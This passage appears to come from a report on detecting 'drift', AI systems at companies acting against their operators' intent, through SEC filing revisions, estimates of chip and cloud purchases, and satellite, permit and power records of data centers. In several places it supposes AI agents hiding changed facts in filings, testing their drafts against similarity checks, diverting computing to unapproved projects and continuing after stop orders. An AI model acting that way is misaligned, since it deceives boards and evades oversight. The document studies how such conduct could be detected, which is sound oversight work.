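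In half of the 1,901 incidents where the company had filed reports both before and after, its risk factors didn't mention that type of risk before the incident or in the next filing. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. The matching was generous enough that when Microsoft's chatbot made things up, the company's earlier sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as a warning.

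Disclosure depended heavily on the kind of harm. Companies had disclosed, or soon did disclose, the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as crashes involving driver-assistance software, but for 2% of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms. These include mass disinformation, damage to the information people share, and the concentration of power. For concentration of power, companies failed to disclose the risk in 38 of 40 incidents. Neither percentage covers the category closest to drift, AI that pursues an objective against its operators' intent, because the coding scheme places it outside both groups.

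Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm when somebody can make them pay for it, and that harms to the public rarely give any one person a claim. This explanation fits their figures fairly well, though they could observe only disclosures, not costs. It implies that companies would disclose little about drift, because shareholders could sue over it only after they found out.

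New language about AI risk is also weak evidence because most companies apparently add it in response to news about AI in general. Of the 972 occasions in the study on which a company began to disclose a type of AI risk, 94% fell in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT, and only 6% followed an incident of the same type at the same company within the past year. Similarly, cybersecurity warnings in filings used to be associated with later breaches, but the association weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to include the warnings regardless of their exposure. In the terms of the previous section, the likelihood ratio of a new paragraph about AI risk is close to 1.

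An unchanged paragraph isn't reassuring either. In 88% of the 845 cases where a company disclosed the type of risk both before and after an incident, the next filing either repeated the old passage or changed it without adding anything about that risk. Only 23 revisions named the product, technology or harm involved, so an investigator who relied on changes in wording would have missed nearly all of these incidents.

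*The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) used a stricter test, whether a reader could identify the particular incident. It took 307 incidents involving 21 US-listed companies and searched each company's 8-Ks, 10-Ks and 10-Qs for the following 12 months. Companies specifically identified 4 of the incidents, or at most 7 counting those that appeared only as a lawsuit or investigation. For another 278, the filings contained generic language about a similar technology or harm, and in 194 of these cases the language matched only the technology or only the harm.

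The few incidents that did appear mostly involved large sums or legal proceedings. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges when it closed a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car company. To test their search, Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings in full for 40 of the incidents where they had found nothing specific, and found no missed disclosures.

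Neither study shows that any company broke the law, since many of these incidents were presumably immaterial. Both rely on databases built largely from press reports, in which a few large technology companies account for most of the matched cases. It is unknown how companies treat failures that no journalist has noticed, though it would be surprising if they were more forthcoming about those. Most AI incidents can't be checked against SEC filings, because they involve no company that files with the SEC. This was true of 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents in the larger study. OpenAI was outside the sample for that reason, though it had more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

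### Edits worth a second look

Securities law offers some clues about which edits matter. Investors can't sue under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule over pure silence, although the SEC can enforce the duty to disclose. A company takes a greater legal risk when it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. The SEC has settled such charges with Facebook, the publisher Pearson, and Altaba, formerly Yahoo. A lawyer who learns of an incident therefore has a reason to change "may" to "has", so that edit is worth searching for.

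In its 10-K of January 2026, Meta wrote that its AI initiatives and other new products "may introduce" additional vulnerabilities. From mid-April, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them control of Instagram accounts. In its 10-Q of April 30, Meta changed "may introduce" to "have introduced." It also added AI agents to a list of those whom outsiders might deceive into disclosing information, alongside employees, contractors and vendors.

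Allmendinger and colleagues classed Meta's revision as unspecific, and the company may have planned it before the hack. Still, the new list suggests that AI agents now have access to data that attackers want. This helps indicate the extent of automation but is not evidence of drift. Both edits are far too small to affect the score of a whole report.

Deletions probably deserve more attention than additions, because companies accumulate warnings and seldom remove them. After 852 incidents of a type the company had already disclosed as a risk, the company dropped that risk from its next filing in only 7 cases. Four of those deletions followed settled lawsuits, and the other three followed the end of temporary remote-work arrangements. Promises may be rarer than warnings, but similar reasoning should apply to them. A company that no longer keeps a promise can't safely repeat it, and leaving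 it out is safer than explaining the change.

If the insurer's sentence about employees reviewing all automated decisions disappeared and nothing replaced it, it would be worth asking the company why. The first insurer could answer easily because its board voted for the change, but the second insurer's directors might be surprised to learn that the reviews had stopped.

### When AI drafts the filing

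Companies adapted to machine readers well before AI could write an annual report. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang, 2020) found that companies whose filings attracted more automated downloads made them easier for software to process. After two researchers published a list in 2011 of words that count as negative in financial documents, these companies cut back on those words in particular. *Lazy Prices* uses the same researchers' dictionary to judge tone. Companies could presumably learn to evade similarity scores too.

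AI drafting is a more basic problem for the method. People write a 10-K by copying last year's and changing what they must, so an edit usually means somebody thought it was worth making. A model can rewrite the whole report in seconds. If it does so every year, as in the last row of the table above, thousands of cosmetic changes will hide one important one. This could happen without any intent to deceive, for instance because a manager asked for a clearer style. A model could also deliberately hide something by keeping the old wording while the facts changed, and run the similarity measures on its own draft before anyone filed it.

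The investigator can compare claims instead of words. She might have a model list every statement in each report about who approves purchases, what limits apply and where the company plans to spend money, then compare the lists. Rewording should make little difference, and a missing limit would stand out. But her AI assistants may leave things out, as AI models did for the researchers who reviewed OpenAI's transcripts. Allmendinger and colleagues made their models support every label with an exact quotation and discarded any label whose quotation did not appear in the source. That catches invented evidence but not omissions, so a person still has to read some of the filings in full.

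Even if nobody can rely on changes in wording, old reports are still a useful record of what the directors told shareholders. Suppose the second insurer wrote in 2023 that it would lease less space and that an executive would approve every contract above $5 million. Later reports can't change that filing, so an outsider can compare it with what the company has since leased and bought, and ask the executive whether she approved the warehouse.

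## Estimating chip and cloud purchases from suppliers' accounts and trade data

Companies' annual reports seldom itemize the computing they buy, but their suppliers also publish accounts, which the companies' own agents can't rewrite. Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, reports its sales every quarter. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, uses such reports to estimate how many chips the makers have sold, which companies own them, and which companies use them. The estimates mostly get rougher at each step. They work fairly well for a few very large companies and not at all for a firm like the second insurer.

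### From revenue to chips

Nvidia divides its data center revenue into computing and networking, which covers the cables and switches that connect chips. Computing has recently made up 80–85% of the total, and all but a few percent of that is hardware. Dividing the hardware revenue by the average price gives the number of chips:

chips sold = data center revenue × computing share × hardware share ÷ average price per chip

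When Nvidia sells several chip models at once, Epoch AI splits the revenue among them, mostly using what executives say on earnings calls. It then divides each model's revenue by its price to estimate how many were sold.

The price is the weakest input, because Nvidia publishes no price list. Analysts' figures for one popular server rack ranged from $36,000 to $49,000 per chip, including networking and other components.

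Nvidia occasionally gives a count that outsiders can check their estimates against. Its chief executive put shipments outside China through October 2025 at 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so its Blackwell figure was about 15% too low.

Epoch AI later found that its code had been using higher prices than intended. With the error fixed, the model's estimate of Hopper chips exceeded the number Nvidia had apparently shipped, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which brought the total back to almost what it had been. The correction was sensible, but the Hopper estimate now depends partly on Nvidia's count and can't serve as an independent check on it. As another check, Epoch AI calculates what share of the world's wafers, chip packaging and memory its counts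 would use. A count that needed more memory than factories made would have to be wrong.

### From chips to owners

US accounting rules require a listed company to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, and how much that customer paid. The company doesn't have to name the customer. Companies under common control count as one customer.

One unnamed direct customer provided 16% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 26, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026). That is about $15 billion. Nvidia's large direct customers are generally server makers and other intermediaries that resell the chips, according to Epoch AI, so a guess that this customer is Microsoft or Meta could easily be wrong.

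Nvidia's statements about its final customers are more useful. For most of 2024 and 2025, it attributed about half of its data center revenue to large cloud providers. In the quarter ending in January 2026, it attributed slightly over half to its top five customers, the "hyperscalers", which Epoch AI takes to be Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Nvidia estimates these shares from purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data.

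These statements limit what the individual shares can be. Analysts had put Microsoft at 21% of data center revenue in 2024 and Amazon and Google at 8% each, for a total of 37%. The large cloud providers are presumably those three plus Oracle, whose share was probably below 8%, so the four came to less than 45%. Since Nvidia's figure for 2025 was about 50%, their combined share must have risen by at least five points. Epoch AI therefore raised Amazon and Google to about 9% each and put Oracle at 7–8%. It left Microsoft at 21% and raised Meta from 11% to 13%, because Meta's capital spending had grown quickly.

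Nvidia's accounts provide third-party evidence about its customers, but Nvidia prepares them itself. Estrada (2026), in *With Jensen Huang back as CEO, Nvidia’s SEC probe puts CFO Colette*, notes reports that the SEC is investigating Nvidia's accounting, though the precise focus is unclear and an investigation doesn't imply wrongdoing. Nvidia has also helped AI startups borrow money to buy its chips. This makes demand for chips harder to judge but matters less for counting them, since chips bought on credit still exist. A bigger problem is that in mid-2025 Nvidia stopped listing Singapore, previously one of five locations, in its breakdown of sales by location.

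### One quarter, worked through

Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 25, 2026. Hyperscale customers accounted for $60.1 billion of this, or 56%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's 8-K. These totals do not show how many chips an individual customer, such as Microsoft, received.

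The five hyperscalers' shares for 2025 add up to just under 60%. If the category still covers the same five companies, scaling their shares down proportionally puts Microsoft at about 20%. A rougher method based on Microsoft's capital spending gave 18% for 2025, so 17–23% seems a fair range.

Large buyers also get discounts, so they receive more chips for each dollar. If hyperscalers have a share h of the market and pay a fraction d less than everyone else, then:

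chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at 0.56 and a discount of 5–10%, this comes to between 1.02 and 1.05.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center revenue | $107.6 billion | $107.6 billion | $107.6 billion |
| Computing share | 80% | 82.5% | 85% |
| Hardware share of computing | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| Price per chip | $49,000 | $43,000 | $38,000 |
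| **Chips sold by Nvidia** | 1.67 million | 2.00 million | 2.38 million |
| Microsoft's share of revenue | 17% | 20% | 23% |
| Adjustment for discount | 1.02 | 1.035 | 1.05 |
| **Chips bought by Microsoft** | 290,000 | 410,000 | 580,000 |
| **In H100-equivalents** | 0.73 million | 1.05 million | 1.46 million |

The low and high columns are unlikely because they assume that all the errors push the result in the same direction. Epoch AI instead draws each input at random from its range many times and reports the middle 90% of the results. If each range in the table is a 90% interval and the errors are independent, this method gives a range of 340,000 to 510,000 chips for Microsoft, or about 0.9 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents.

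The example treats every chip as a GB300, a late Blackwell model with about 2.5 times the computing capacity of an H100. But Nvidia had already begun shipping its next generation, Vera Rubin. If those chips cost more, Nvidia sold fewer chips than the table shows, though each presumably has more computing capacity.

The date when chips start running is also uncertain. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server maker, and the chips may not start running until weeks or months later. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters, and estimates that only about 69% of the chips Google owned at the end of 2025 were running. The delay has such a large effect because sales are growing so fast.

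### What customs records add

Customs records cover goods that cross a border, whoever sold them. Almost every country classifies goods under the Harmonized System, in which the first six digits of a code mean the same thing everywhere. A processor on its own falls under 8542.31. On a circuit board it is usually classified as a computer part, under 8473.30, and inside a finished server it usually falls under 8471.50. None of these codes separates AI hardware from other computing hardware, so a rack of Nvidia's best chips can share a code with an e-mail server.

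The US government publishes the value and quantity of imports by product code and country about five weeks after the end of each month, but leaves out the importers' names. Investigators look for those names in bills of lading, which carriers issue for each shipment. A bill of lading normally lists the sender, the recipient, the ports, the weight and number of packages, and a short description of the goods. US Customs releases much of this information from ships' manifests, and data vendors sell it within days.

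US shipment records have large gaps. An importer can ask US Customs to keep its name confidential, and many bills of lading name only a freight forwarder. The released records cover sea freight, but many AI servers travel by air because they are valuable for their weight. Vendors also sell shipment records from some other countries, and a few of those include air freight.

Assembly abroad also makes trade data harder to interpret. Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes a chip, a contractor in Mexico builds it into a server, and a truck takes the server to Texas. US statistics will show a computer from Mexico, and Taiwan's will show a processor going to Mexico, so adding the two figures counts the chip twice. The truck shipment has no public bill of lading, and neither country's statistics identify the company that will use the server. Such routes are common. Epoch AI notes that about 20% of Nvidia's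 revenue in the year to January 2026 came from customers with headquarters in Taiwan, and Nvidia estimates that 76% of the data center portion of that revenue was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

Trade data is better for checking totals, such as whether server imports have grown as fast as Nvidia's sales imply, than for finding a particular buyer. A company that imports servers by sea in its own name may show up, but one that buys from a domestic reseller or rents computing from a domestic data center won't, because it imports nothing itself.

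### Owning chips and using them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that the five hyperscalers own more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google alone about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from cloud companies. Ownership is also a poor guide to how much computing the owners use. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center that SpaceX owns in Memphis, and part of the data center next to it. Google, which probably owns more AI chips than anyone else, has agreed to rent 110,000 more from SpaceX. Such rentals don't appear in chip makers' sales or in trade data, because no chip is sold or moved across a border.

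Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five AI developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Middle estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
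| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's statement that it used 1.9 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to a number of chips using the mix of chip models that Nvidia was selling as OpenAI expanded. A separate calculation, from OpenAI's reported cloud spending and the going rental price, gives 1.64 million chips. The two methods roughly agree, which is encouraging, although for the end of 2024 the spending method gave a figure about a third higher than the power method. Anthropic had made no such statement, so the estimate for Anthropic rests mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told investors how much capacity it thought Anthropic had. The estimate for SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because SpaceX has described its two main data centers in some detail.

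Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are divisions of larger companies, and outsiders can estimate how many chips each parent company has much better than they can tell how it uses them. Google has said that about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's models use between 20% and 61% of that half and between 40% and 81% of the other half. In total, DeepMind could be using 32% to 67% of Google's running chips.

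Meta presents a similar problem because it divides its chips between its AI lab and the systems that choose posts and advertisements for its social networks, and it doesn't publish the split. Early in 2025 it said that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business, but capital spending also covers things unrelated to AI. The documentation puts the lab's share at 33–81% and calls the estimate "pretty rough".

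If researchers who specialize in estimating chip use can't tell whether DeepMind uses a third of Google's chips or two thirds, they would be unlikely to notice an AI system at an ordinary company moving capacity from an approved project to an unapproved one.

### How large a purchase has to be

A purchase can show up in a supplier's accounts if it passes the threshold of 10% of the supplier's revenue. For Nvidia in the quarter to October 2026, 10% of revenue was $11.6 billion. After allowing for networking, that would buy about 215,000 chips at $43,000 each, or 550,000 H100-equivalents. The accounts would still show only an unnamed customer, quite possibly a server maker.

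The threshold is lower at smaller suppliers. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI, had revenue of about $2 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Two customers provided 45% and 20% of it, and nobody else passed 10%. Epoch AI concluded that the two were almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, and therefore that Meta, which had signed a $14.2 billion contract with CoreWeave, was still paying it at most $800 million a year. The absence of a disclosure was informative because Meta's contract was public and large. For a cloud company, the threshold works out as follows:

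smallest visible rental = 10% of the supplier's annual revenue ÷ (price per hour × 8,760 hours)

At $2 per H100-equivalent per hour, $800 million a year rents about 46,000 H100-equivalents. At $1.34, closer to the price on long contracts, it rents about 68,000.

An insurer that rents 2,000 H100-equivalents at $2 an hour each pays $35 million a year, which is about 0.4% of CoreWeave's revenue at that quarter's rate and a negligible share of a hyperscaler's. The insurer would account for more than 10% of revenue only at a cloud company with revenue below $350 million a year, and many cloud companies that small are private and file no public accounts.

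The insurer would be just as hard to detect if it bought the chips. It would need about 800 GB300s, too few to show up in an estimate of Nvidia's total sales. In the example above, the 90% interval for those sales extends roughly 250,000 chips below the middle estimate and somewhat further above it.

A purchase would also have to be very large to change an estimate of one company's capacity. OpenAI could have used 440,000 more H100-equivalents than the middle estimate and still have been within the estimate's interval. That is more than four times the size of a site that *How to Catch a GPU* describes as difficult to conceal. Chip accounting would miss such a site, but satellite images or power records might well reveal it.

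### Who does see the purchase

The cloud provider sees the most. It knows who opened the account, which chips the customer reserved and for how many hours, and often where the traffic goes, but usually not what the computing is for. If the insurer's agents rent through a reseller, the provider may know only the reseller.

The insurer's outside auditor can examine the ledger, the contracts and the invoices. Auditors check samples, however, and concentrate on errors large enough to mislead shareholders, so a correctly recorded $35 million cloud bill might get no attention at an insurer with billions in annual claims. But the auditor is probably the best placed of the three to help, because it reports to the board's audit committee and can ask which director or executive approved the contract.

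The bank that processes the payments sees each one's date, amount and recipient. Banks look for signs of money laundering and fraud, and a regular payment to a well-known cloud company would look ordinary. The bank might question a series of payments to a new reseller with no other customers.

None of these records is public, so an investor or journalist generally needs a leak to see them. For a firm of the insurer's size, outside estimates of computing are therefore most useful after a regulator has grounds from some other sign to ask for the invoices.

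### When growth is unexplained

Growth in computing capacity alone is weak evidence of drift. OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold in two years, and its leaders had openly sought money for the expansion. But OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. If its suppliers' accounts implied $80 billion, its directors would have good reason to ask where the other $30 billion had gone.

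A company may have a good explanation for a gap between its estimated purchases and the computing it has accounted for. Companies reserve chips early when they expect a shortage, sign long contracts to get a lower price, and rent out what they don't need. The estimate could also be wrong, most likely because it assumed the wrong price. An investigator should first check whether the gap persists for several quarters and whether a different method, such as starting from power instead of spending, also finds it. A gap that passes both tests would show that the company has more computing than it has accounted for. It wouldn't show whether a person or an AI system ordered it, or whether the board had approved it in private.

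Steady spending on computing is not much reassurance either. The insurer's agents could make claims processing more efficient and use the freed capacity for something the board never approved, and neither the insurer's cloud bill nor its suppliers' accounts would change.

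## Measuring data centers from images, permits and power records

Errors in chip accounting could be large enough to hide a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, but the site itself is physically large. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW), roughly as much as 130,000 American homes. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. The owner also has to apply for building permits, and local officials keep records of the applications.

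### Finding the site

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group finds and measures AI data centers for its public database. Most searches start with a news story, a company announcement or someone else's list. For example, Epoch AI's researchers read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, but they had no address, so they searched satellite images of the county for a large area of freshly cleared land. They then matched the buildings there to an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana.

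Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels ten meters wide, which is enough to show cleared land and new buildings. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less, which an investigator usually has to buy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer.

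From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse. Three kinds of equipment together give it away:

- Cooling units are boxes with fans on top, on the roof or along the walls.
- Backup generators are narrower boxes without fans, in a neat row beside the building. Most run on diesel.
- A substation, which connects the site to the grid, is usually a gray lot full of transformers and cables. In China and the Gulf it may be inside a building of its own.

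If the edges of the building show only trucks and loading bays, it probably is a warehouse.

Builders clear the land, lay foundations, put up the steel frame, and add the roof and walls. They install the cooling equipment and substation near the end. According to the Federation, most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening. Images from the middle of construction are worth keeping because the foundations, which the roof soon hides, may show how many rows of computer racks a hall will hold.

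Dated images also let outsiders check a company's claims about its progress. On April 21, 2025, Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its new site in Ajman were complete. An image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and later moved the first phase to December 2026. Such optimism is common in construction, so a late building is almost no evidence of drift.

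### What the paperwork adds

Images show what a builder has already done. Permits and agreements show what it plans to do, sometimes before anyone clears the land.

| Evidence | When it usually appears | What it reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-connection request | Before construction, sometimes by years | The power the developer wants and the rough location | Many requests never lead to a building |
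| Tax agreement | Before construction | The promised investment and the company receiving the tax break | Describes a plan, often a generous one |
| Air permit application | Before the builder installs generators or turbines | The number and size of the engines, often also the address, owner, blueprints and number of buildings | Backup power can be far below the site's peak demand |
| Building permit | Before and during construction | Floor area, type of work, often the contractor | Some local governments don't put them online |
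| Water permit | Before the cooling system starts | How much water the site may use, which hints at the type of cooling | Air-cooled sites need little water |
| Images of cleared land and foundations | The first months of construction | The size of the site and number of buildings | The purpose is still unclear |
| Images of cooling units, generators and substation | The last months before opening | Cooling capacity, and from it an estimate of computing power | One type of cooling unit is easy to mistake for another |

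The air permit is usually the best document to look for first. Nearly every data center has diesel generators and needs a permit for their emissions. Operators used to install enough backup generators to cover a site's peak demand, so an investigator could estimate that demand by adding up the generators' capacity. Epoch AI warns that this works less well for the largest AI data centers, which increasingly have much less backup power than they would need at peak. The owner named on the permit may also be a company set up only to hold the site.

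### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. The researchers fitted these relationships to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Two formulas do the rest:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak power usage effectiveness

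IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can use. The cooling overhead is somewhat above 1, because the cooling system also removes heat from power supplies and lights. Peak power usage effectiveness is the whole site's maximum power divided by its IT power. When it has no better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a ratio of 1.2 for very large operators such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else.

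At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gave 210.5 MW of cooling for all seven, or about 30 MW each. A permit document gave the capacity in a different form, as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By an industry convention, 3 gallons per minute make one cooling tower ton, which removes 4,396 watts of heat:

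144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, a good result for a method that starts with counting fans. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the database entry for the site, lists only 79 MW of IT power per building, or about 95 MW of total facility power if the usual factor of 1.2 applies. Cooling overhead can't explain the gap between 79 MW and the 210.5 MW of cooling capacity, since dividing 210.5 MW by 1.2 still leaves 175 MW. Epoch AI has presumably allowed for something else, such as spare towers. The permit therefore confirms how much heat the towers can remove, but the power of the computers inside is still an estimate.

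Getting from power to computing adds another step, and Omaha shows how much depends on it:

| Omaha building | Opening (estimated) | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 | 79 MW | 401,000 |

Building 5 would have ten times the computing capacity of Building 1 with the same power, because newer chips do more work per watt. Nobody outside Google has counted these chips. Epoch AI infers their type from the building's opening date and the chips Google owned at the time, and it infers the opening date from the images. It dated Building 1's opening to April 2024 because the roof had been complete for six months and the surrounding equipment had looked finished for five.

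When Epoch AI does know how many chips a site has, it can work in the other direction:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The last factor covers the other IT equipment. Epoch AI trusts this formula more than the one based on cooling, but companies rarely publish the number of chips.

### How far to trust the estimates

Epoch AI had six estimates of total facility power per building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Some came from direct reports of the site's power, and others from the cooling equipment or the chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the researchers judged 147 MW the most trustworthy. The estimates differed by more than a third even though the site is one of the world's best-documented data centers, so a single estimate for an obscure one should have a wide margin of error.

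Misidentified equipment causes much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's researchers mistook the cooling units for evaporative towers, and their model estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), about ten times the figure for an Abilene building. They later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. They could tell that something was wrong because no building of that size could use so much power, but an error of 50% would have looked reasonable.

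Epoch AI estimates that its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For a figure of 100 MW, that is a range of 71 to 140 MW. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, its cooling model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But it had adjusted the model to fit those same figures, so the model may be less accurate at a new site.

On December 3, 2026, the database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. A year earlier, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put coverage at about 15%, with 13 sites. Coverage is still so incomplete that an investigator who finds no entry for a company learns very little.

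Some of the missing sites are under 100 MW. These attract less news coverage, and many are in ordinary buildings in towns. Some large buildings are also hard to measure. For example, one of Amazon's standard data centers can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips but has no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips generate more heat in less space.

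The most serious gap for detecting drift is the lack of information about who uses the machines. AI companies and their cloud providers often keep their arrangement for a given building secret. Even for Omaha, where Google owns both the site and the chips, the database lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks that entry "speculative".

### Tracking the electricity

An organization that wants more electricity can ask the local utility for it, sign a contract with a power plant, or generate its own.

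Developers ask utilities for power early, but their requests add up to far more than they will build. The chief executive of Vistra, a US power company, blamed speculation by developers for overstated queues (Howland, 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*). A developer can ask several utilities to supply the same project and build with whichever answers first. Utilities and regulators are introducing special terms for large customers to screen out such requests (Martucci, 2026, *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*). The US Department of Energy also wants a way to track each project until it opens, is scaled back or is canceled (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). The department wants to charge the right customers for new power plants, but the tracking would also let investigators see which requests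 were serious.

A utility's statements about a particular site can be more useful. For Colossus, the data center xAI built in Memphis, the city's utility published the locations and capacities of two substations, one of 8 MW and one of 150 MW. Satellite images later showed a third substation about as big as the 150 MW one. The Federation of American Scientists inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW, which matches the utility's statement that xAI had asked for another 150 MW.

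Under a power purchase agreement, a company agrees to buy electricity from a particular plant for years at a set price. Buyers often announce these contracts, especially for wind, solar and nuclear power. In most of the United States, sellers also have to list their wholesale contracts in quarterly reports to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). But many of these agreements are purely financial. One side pays the other the difference between the agreed price and the market price, and the plant delivers no electricity to the buyer's buildings. A 200 MW contract is therefore a reason to ask what the company expects to power, but it doesn't prove that the company has a 200 MW data center.

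On-site power plants are easier to detect because gas turbines have tall exhaust stacks and need air permits. The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group, cites a count by the research firm Cleanview of at least 46 data centers that generate power on site, with a combined capacity of 56 GW. That averages 1.2 GW each, so much of the capacity must still be at the planning stage. But the turbines don't have to be next to the computers. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that xAI put the turbines for its second Memphis data center across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. A search of only Tennessee's permits would have missed them.

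The clearest example of outsiders catching a company exceeding a written limit comes from the turbines at xAI's first Memphis site. By the Federation's account, xAI had permits for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs from a commissioned flight at the end of March 2025 showed 35. Residents complained, and xAI began to remove the extra ones. In July it received approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The method worked because the limit was public, the turbines were large and the neighbors cared about the air. However, the limit was set by a regulator, and nothing suggests that xAI's owners had objected to the turbines.

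### Energy-reporting duties

Outsiders could measure data centers more easily if all of them had to publish their electricity use. Governments in the United States and Europe are collecting more of this information, but they plan to publish little of it for individual sites.

The United States does not yet have a national survey of data center energy use. On November 27, 2026, the Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed an annual survey of every data center designed for at least 1 MW of IT power. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the agency expects about 1,400 responses a year, starting in 2027, and will take comments until January 26. In a letter to two senators earlier in 2026, the EIA had described its pilot studies as preparation for a mandatory survey, but the proposal doesn't specify whether companies will have to respond.

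The EIA would publish only aggregate figures. Federal law would protect the answers and restrict their use to statistics, so even another regulator couldn't use them to investigate a company.

Other American measures may identify large users of electricity more directly. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from a Taiwanese news outlet, reports that FERC has approved a proposal for utilities to report customers of 50 MW or more to a registry of large loads. A bill that Congress passed on December 1 would also add computing sites to an existing EIA form. The registry could be a good place to look for a large hidden site if outsiders get access to it.

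In the European Union, operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power must report every year by May 15. The reports cover subjects including energy, computing equipment and data traffic, according to EUDCA, the industry's trade association. The European Commission publishes the results only in aggregate. An EU directive calls for some facts about each site to be public, including its owner, operator and municipality, but a later regulation treats the site reports as confidential. EUDCA explains that public access depends on how each member state has written the directive into its own law.

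The European Commission approved a public label for individual data centers in September 2026. Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme* notes that the European Parliament and Council then had two months to examine it. The first labels are due by August 15, 2027. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) summarizes the July draft, in which the label grades a site's energy and water efficiency from A to G and shows where its energy comes from. The energy grade depends on the ratio of the site's total energy use to the energy its computers use, so a site could double its computing and keep the same grade.

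The other figures that operators report about a site stay confidential, according to the law firm Philip Lee. The rules also exempt data centers that support only defense and civil protection, which would hide some government agencies' computing altogether.

### Drift that needs a building and drift that doesn't

An organization that secretly accumulates computing capacity leaves traces if it builds a large site, and few other sites resemble one of 130 MW. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW. That estimate is probably too low, according to its source, but a determined group could still check each site on a list of that length.

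However, the footprint of a given amount of computing is shrinking. Chips deliver about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year as the year before, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. If that continues, chips three years newer than the H100 would need only about 32 MW to match 100,000 H100s.

A new data center is much more suspicious at some organizations than at others. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so it is normal for a cloud company to break ground on another enormous site, but the same project at an insurer would need an explanation.

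Most other kinds of drift could happen on existing capacity. If an AI-run cloud company began to serve a party its board had never approved, it could give that party time on chips it already had, and the cooling fans outside would look the same. A program that continued after a stop order would already have its building, and hiding activity from the board requires no construction.

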